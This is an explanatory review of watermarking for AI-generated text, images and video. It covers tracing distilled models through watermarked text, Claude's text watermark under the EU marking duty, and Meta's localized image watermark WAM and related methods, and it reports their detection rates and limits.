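Annotators compared 6,000 pairs of answers, one watermarked and one not, and had no preference in 79% of cases. They preferred the watermarked answer 643 times and the unmarked one 620 times. Average accuracy on 12 benchmarks was 70.6% both with and without the watermark at one setting, and 69.1% with it and 69.3% without it at another. Coding scores fell by about two points, which the authors attribute mainly to small omissions, such as a missing library import. The watermark added at most 0.3% to the time to generate each token.

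### Tracing a distilled model

*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) cites 2026 reports from Anthropic and Google's threat-intelligence group that outsiders were collecting the output of commercial models on a large scale to train competing ones. A watermark cannot prevent this practice, known as distillation, but it might provide evidence of it.

Sander and colleagues tested this with a 14-billion-parameter teacher, a version of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, and a three-billion-parameter student from Alibaba's Qwen family. The teacher wrote out its reasoning on 5,000 mathematics problems, and its text was marked with the TextSeal watermark. The researchers kept the 2,352 solutions that passed checks for correctness and repetition, and trained the student on them. The student's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 64.5% to 79.9%. Training on unmarked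 solutions raised it to 75.5%, so the watermark did not make the teacher's text less useful for training a copy.

They then ran the student over its training texts in reading mode. The p-value was 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ with entropy weighting, compared with 2.1 × 10⁻⁸⁴ without it. Plain Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text also left clear traces. When every method had the same amount of training data, plain Gumbel-max left the strongest trace, so the second key has a drawback here too.

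These p-values come from the open and supervised setting, the easiest of the four in the 2024 paper. A company testing a rival's closed model has neither that model's predictions nor its exact training texts.

### Testing a closed rival

Copiers also spread their queries over many accounts and resellers, so the company may not know which of its answers they collected. Chang and colleagues, including Sander and Fernandez, address this harder case in an October 2026 paper.

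The 2024 test for closed models counts favoured tokens, and it works only where short sequences from the watermarked text recur in the suspect's answers. The new test looks for a more diffuse resemblance:

1. Ask the suspect model about 1,900 questions and collect its answers.
2. Have the teacher answer other questions from the same field, once with the real key and once with each of 999 decoy keys that nobody has used before.
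3. Pass each collection of answers through a small separate model and compute the change in its parameters (the gradient) that would make those answers more likely.
4. Remove from every gradient the directions that are common among ordinary models, since these reflect the subject and the style.
5. Rank the 1,000 keys by how closely their gradients match the suspect's.

If the suspect model never trained on the watermarked text, the real key is equally likely to land at any rank. It comes first by chance once in 1,000 tests, so ranking first gives a p-value of 0.001.

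Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 students of 24 different designs for each window length. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the new test detected 79% of the students with a one-token window, compared with 29% for the 2024 test. With a three-token window, the length used in TextSeal's own experiments, the new test detected 45% and the 2024 test 1.3%. With the same teacher and student models as in the TextSeal distillation test, the new test detected 88% of students and the 2024 test 1%. Many of the students the new test missed had failed to learn mathematics from the teacher.

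The improvement is large, but a negative result does not rule out that a model was trained on watermarked text. The test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training texts were watermarked. The questions also have to match the subject of the training texts. Student models trained on mathematics showed almost no trace of the watermark when the questions were about code or general conversation.

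With a three-token window, further training on unmarked text almost completely hid the trace in the students' answers. At a 1% false positive rate, the new test detected it in at most 4% of these students, while the open-model test, which used the original training texts, still detected it in at least 95%. With a one-token window, the open-model test detected it in at least 82%. Rewriting a teacher's outputs before training on them can also remove such marks from the student's writing.

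With 999 decoys, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.001, whereas the open-model test reached 10⁻¹¹⁰. Reaching even 10⁻⁵ would take about 100,000 keys, and the teacher would have to generate a new set of answers for each one.

A text watermark doesn't help if the student model isn't trained on the teacher's text. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies students that write their own answers and receive only scores from another company's model. The scoring model slightly raises or lowers the scores according to a secret list of preferences, such as for one of two equally good ways to structure a program. After many rounds of training, the student's answers tend to follow these preferences. In their final test, the researchers detected all eight marked students and wrongly flagged none of 40 other models. This is a different kind of mark from Sander's, and the company has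 to build it into the scores in advance.

### Claude's watermark and the EU marking duty

European law now gives companies a reason to watermark besides tracing. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content in a way that machines can detect. Anthropic signed the accompanying code of practice and began marking the output of its Claude models worldwide, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (2026).

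Anthropic watermarks text with a version of SynthID-Text, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026). The company is also adding the watermark to models it released before August. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that the mark may be unreliable on some of these models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, when a customer changes the sampling settings.

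Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the marking rules, but watermarked text can also leave a trace in other models trained on it. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, the test detected 78% of student models at a false positive rate of 0.1% when the teacher model used SynthID-Text with a three-token window. The teacher was a small model and the students trained only on its text, so the detection rate for models trained on Claude's output could be very different.

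The marks will also appear in text that people regard as their own. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press release that a person drafts and Claude tidies or translates. As more such text appears online, more developers are likely to train on some of it without knowing, so a faint trace in a model will be weaker evidence that its developer copied Claude on purpose.

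## How can a watermark mark part of an image, and does it last?

The EU's marking duty covers images as well as text, and people often edit images by adding captions, cropping, or pasting a generated figure into a real photograph. Most image watermarks spread one message over the whole picture, and their detectors return a single result for it. When the marked part is only a small share of the final image, the signal becomes too weak to detect.

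A single verdict for a whole image would be awkward even if the detector never missed a watermark. An artist who used AI to repaint one corner of a picture may object to the label "AI-generated", but if small areas don't count, anyone can hide generated material inside a larger image. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages*, avoid this choice by giving a verdict for every pixel. Sander and Fernandez contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at ICLR 2025. AudioSeal, an earlier watermark from a team that included Fernandez, could locate marked stretches of sound but couldn't separate several messages. TextSeal later dealt with a similar problem in text by searching for marked passages.

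### How Watermark Anything works

The Watermark Anything Model, or WAM, consists of two neural networks. A small one, the embedder, adds the watermark, and a much larger one, the extractor, finds and reads it. The researchers train the two together on 118,000 photographs, repeating these steps:

1. The embedder compresses a 256 × 256 image into a 32 × 32 grid and attaches the same 32-bit message to every point of the grid. From this it computes a faint pattern and adds it to the pixels.
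2. A program picks a random shape, such as a rectangle, a brush stroke or the outline of an object. It keeps the watermark only inside the shape, or only outside it, and restores the original pixels elsewhere.
3. The program then edits the image as a user might, for instance by rotating, blurring, brightening or compressing it. If the edit moves pixels, the shape moves with them, so the correct answer is still known.
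4. The extractor computes 33 numbers for each pixel. One is the estimated probability that the pixel carries a watermark, and the other 32 are estimates of the message bits.
5. Training adjusts both networks to reduce two kinds of error, wrong verdicts on pixels and wrong bits in the pixels that are marked.

Making a watermark less visible means weakening it, which makes it less robust, so the researchers train in two stages. In the first, they ignore visibility, and the extractor learns from a clearly visible pattern. In the second, they scale the pattern at each pixel by an estimate of how much change the eye would miss there. The eye misses little in a clear sky and more along edges and in textures. Further training then makes up for the weaker signal.

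The second stage also places up to three different messages in separate parts of one image. Without this, the extractor tends to read the same wrong message everywhere. For larger images, WAM computes the pattern at 256 × 256 and enlarges it to fit.

### Two messages in one picture

Suppose someone pastes a generated dog and a generated car onto a photograph of a street. The two objects come from different companies that both use WAM, each with its own 32-bit message. Each object covers 10% of the picture, or about 6,550 of the 65,536 pixels the extractor processes.

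The extractor should flag about 13,100 pixels and leave the street unflagged. WAM reads a single message by averaging the bits over all flagged pixels. That would fail here because two random 32-bit messages differ in about 16 places, where half of the flagged pixels would give a 0 and the other half a 1.

WAM instead groups pixels by the message read at each one, using the standard clustering algorithm DBSCAN. In the paper's tests, two pixels count as neighbours if their messages differ by at most one bit. A group can form only around a pixel with at least 1,000 neighbours, and it grows by adding the neighbours of any member that also has at least 1,000. The dog's pixels form one group and the car's another, while DBSCAN drops pixels with garbled messages as noise. The user gets two messages and a map of where each one applies, without having to know in advance how many messages there are.

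WAM can still classify the whole picture as watermarked or not by comparing the share of flagged pixels with a threshold that the user chooses. The threshold in the tests was 7%, so this picture, with about 20% of its pixels flagged, would count as watermarked.

### How well it finds small regions

Sander and colleagues compared WAM with five older methods, adjusting their strength so that all the watermarks changed the pictures by a similar amount. The table shows the share of marked pictures each method detected. In the first two tests, only 10% of the picture carried the watermark, and in the third, an AI tool had repainted about 30% of a fully marked picture.

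| Method | Marked piece in the original picture | Marked piece in another picture | Partly repainted | Unmarked pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAM | 99.9% | 100% | 97.9% | 0.04% |
| FNNS | 36.3% | 41.1% | 89.4% | 0.10% |
| TrustMark | 2.0% | 1.3% | 39.4% | 2.88% |
| DCT-DWT | 1.1% | 0.5% | 47.8% | 0.02% |
| HiDDeN | 0.8% | 0.9% | 44.7% | 0.08% |
| SSL | 0.6% | 0.1% | 67.7% | 0.00% |

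The test puts FNNS at somewhat of a disadvantage. FNNS still recovered about 88% of the message bits from the small pieces, but the researchers used only 16 of its 48 bits for detection and allowed one error. A detector that used all 48 bits would probably have flagged many more of these pictures.

WAM also recovered about 31 of 32 bits when the watermark covered a tenth of a 256 × 256 image. When the researchers then kept only a quarter of the image, leaving a marked area 2.5% the size of the original, WAM still recovered about 25 bits. EditGuard, the only other method in the comparison that locates watermarks, did not withstand this.

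The researchers put five messages into separate regions of an image, each covering 10% of it. After a horizontal flip and a change of contrast, WAM recovered more than 95% of the bits, counting only the groups that the clustering found. The overlap between the predicted and true marked areas was 85% of their combined area. The method failed when the researchers also applied moderate JPEG compression, which is a serious limitation in practice because websites often compress uploaded images.

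WAM can also miss small marked regions when false alarms must be very rare. In a separate test with 1,000 unmarked images, it caught all the pictures with a small marked piece at a false positive rate of 1%, but none at 0.01%. Stable Signature, an earlier watermark by Fernandez and others, caught 81% at the stricter rate. WAM probably missed them because it scores a picture by its share of flagged pixels, so a picture that is one-tenth marked scores only about 0.1. With 1,000 unmarked images, a rate of 0.01% allows no false alarms, so a single unmarked image with a higher score would raise the threshold above the scores of all the pictures with a small marked piece.

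### The weaknesses its authors admit

WAM's message is only 32 bits long, which allows about four billion different messages. Other methods store more than 100 bits, but Sander and colleagues found it difficult to train WAM on longer messages. They chose instead to make the message survive in a small area, and they argue that 32 bits are enough for most uses because WAM can detect the watermark without the message.

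The watermark is also sometimes visible, especially in very bright or very dark areas and in animal fur. Making it fainter makes it harder to recover. At half the normal strength, the share of bits recovered after a combination of edits fell from 89% to 71%, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers deliberately tried to remove watermarks with an image generator, strong processing reduced WAM to the level of guessing, and the other methods did little better.

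### What came after

*Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to make watermarks less visible. Sander is the seventh of its eight authors. Earlier methods typically limited visibility with formulas for the difference between two images, and many of these formulas treat a change in a smooth sky like the same change in a rough texture. Pixel Seal replaces the formulas with a second network, which is trained to distinguish marked images from unmarked ones while the embedder is trained to make them indistinguishable to it. The watermark is strong early in training and becomes fainter only after the extractor has learned to read it. When the researchers made it faint from the start, the extractor never did better than guessing.

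On 1,000 images made with Meta's own generator, WAM scored 0.95 and Pixel Seal 0.34 on a scale where 1 means that 75% of people would notice the difference from the original. After a combination of common edits to these images, Pixel Seal recovered 91% of its 256 bits, while WAM recovered 62% of its 32. Pixel Seal is therefore the better choice for marking a whole image, but it returns only one message per image and no map of the marked pixels. *Mask Image Watermarking* (2025) continues the work on maps with MaskMark, a model whose decoder has a separate part used only to find the marked pixels. WAM's extractor finds them and reads the message together.

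The Pixel Seal and WAM papers differ on how to limit false alarms. In the Pixel Seal paper, Souček and colleagues always embed the same message and calculate the probability that an unmarked image would match it equally well by chance. This gives a p-value without any tests on unmarked images, but it assumes that the bits read from such images are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The WAM paper cites earlier work by Fernandez and others in which neither was true. Extremely small p-values for images are therefore less trustworthy than they look, and an operator should also measure false alarms on real photographs, as Sander and colleagues did for WAM.

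Anyone who runs an openly released image generator can switch off a watermark that a separate program adds afterward, sometimes by deleting a single line of code. In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) build the mark into the generator instead. Sander is the seventh of nine authors. Many generators first produce a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels. In one model the team tested, the latent has 8,192 numbers and the finished picture has 786,432, so marking the latent can be up to 20 times faster than marking the pixels.

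The researchers then either train the generator on marked latents until it produces them itself, or train the decoder to add the mark. The first method resembles how a language model picks up a watermark from its training text, except that here the developer intends it. Marking latents instead of pixels makes the watermark somewhat less robust. Before the researchers built it into the generator, the latent watermark kept 84% of its bits after combined edits, compared with 97% for a similar pixel watermark.

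### From images to video

Video is harder to watermark than a still image because it has many frames and is compressed. A common video format stores some frames in full and the others mostly as differences from neighbouring frames. It also discards fine detail, which might remove a faint watermark. *Video Seal* (Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues, 2024) adapts image watermarking to these conditions. Sander did not co-write the paper, but its embedder attaches the message in a similar way to WAM's.

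Video Seal computes a pattern for every fourth frame and copies it to the next three, which saves time but can leave faint shadows when objects move quickly. The extractor reads each frame separately and averages the results, so errors in single frames partly cancel out. Training starts with still images and then moves to compressed video clips. Compression has no usable gradient, so training passes the error back to the embedder as if compression had changed nothing.

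In tests that combined compression with other edits, Video Seal recovered 73% of its bits and WAM, applied to video in the same way, recovered 55%. Pixel Seal, which was not trained on video, later recovered about 70% in similar tests. That is usually enough to detect its 256-bit watermark but not to read the message reliably.

### Content Seal and the Reuters test

Meta publishes WAM, the latent watermark and the work on radioactivity in its open-source Meta Seal collection, and also uses watermarks in its products. According to Meta's *Video invisible watermarking at scale* (2025), the main advantage of a watermark over a label in a file's metadata is that it can survive edits and conversions that remove the label.

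On 7 July 2026, Meta released Muse Image, an image generator. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026), the generator's pictures carry an invisible watermark, Content Seal, that "stays intact — even when cropped, compressed, resized, or screenshotted". Meta also opened a preview of a public detector. Meta did not name the watermarking model behind Content Seal in the announcement, so results for the product can't be taken as results for WAM or Pixel Seal.

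Three days later, Reuters published a small test, *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped* (Vyas and Davis, 2026), using 40 images generated with Muse Image. The detector verified all the originals but failed on 22 of them (55%) after an ordinary edit. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that the watermark is designed to survive common edits, but that a heavy edit may destroy the signal. With only 40 images, the failure rate for this kind of edit could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%, and other edits could give very different results. Still, the test contradicts the unqualified promise in Meta's announcement. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, says in its guide to detection tools that journalists and researchers have tested Meta's detector less than the more established ones.

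Sarah Barrington, a Berkeley researcher whom Vyas and Davis interviewed, argues that catching even 90% of generated images would be much better than catching none. That is a good reason to use watermarks, but we can conclude little from it about the images a detector doesn't flag.

### Why a missing mark proves little

When a detector finds no watermark in an image, the image may be a real photograph, or it may come from a generator that adds no watermark. An edit may also have removed the watermark, or the image may carry one that the detector cannot read. Meta's detector, for example, looks for Content Seal and not for Google's SynthID.

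Suppose 500 of 1,000 images are generated, and 200 of those come from the company that runs the detector. If the detector flags 90% of that company's images and nothing else, it flags 180. Of the 820 remaining images, 320 are generated, or 39%. Knowing that the detector didn't flag an image therefore lowers the probability that it is generated only from 50% to 39%. If the detector flagged just 45% of the company's images, that probability would fall only to 45%.

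Finding a mark is much stronger evidence, but what it proves depends on the mark. Some watermarks record who uploaded a picture or which device took it, so they can appear in real photographs. People can also forge marks, and Meta Seal includes WMForger, a tool for testing this. Even a genuine photograph can mislead if someone says it shows a different event. In the WAM paper, Sander and colleagues warn that watermarking could make misinformation worse if people rely too heavily on results for undetected images or for real ones used out of context.

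If most of a picture carries WAM's watermark and one area does not, someone may well have changed that area after the picture was marked. In the repainting tests, WAM's map showed some of the altered areas as unmarked. But when the watermark covered 95% of a picture, the extractor tended to label every pixel as watermarked, so a small change could go unnoticed.
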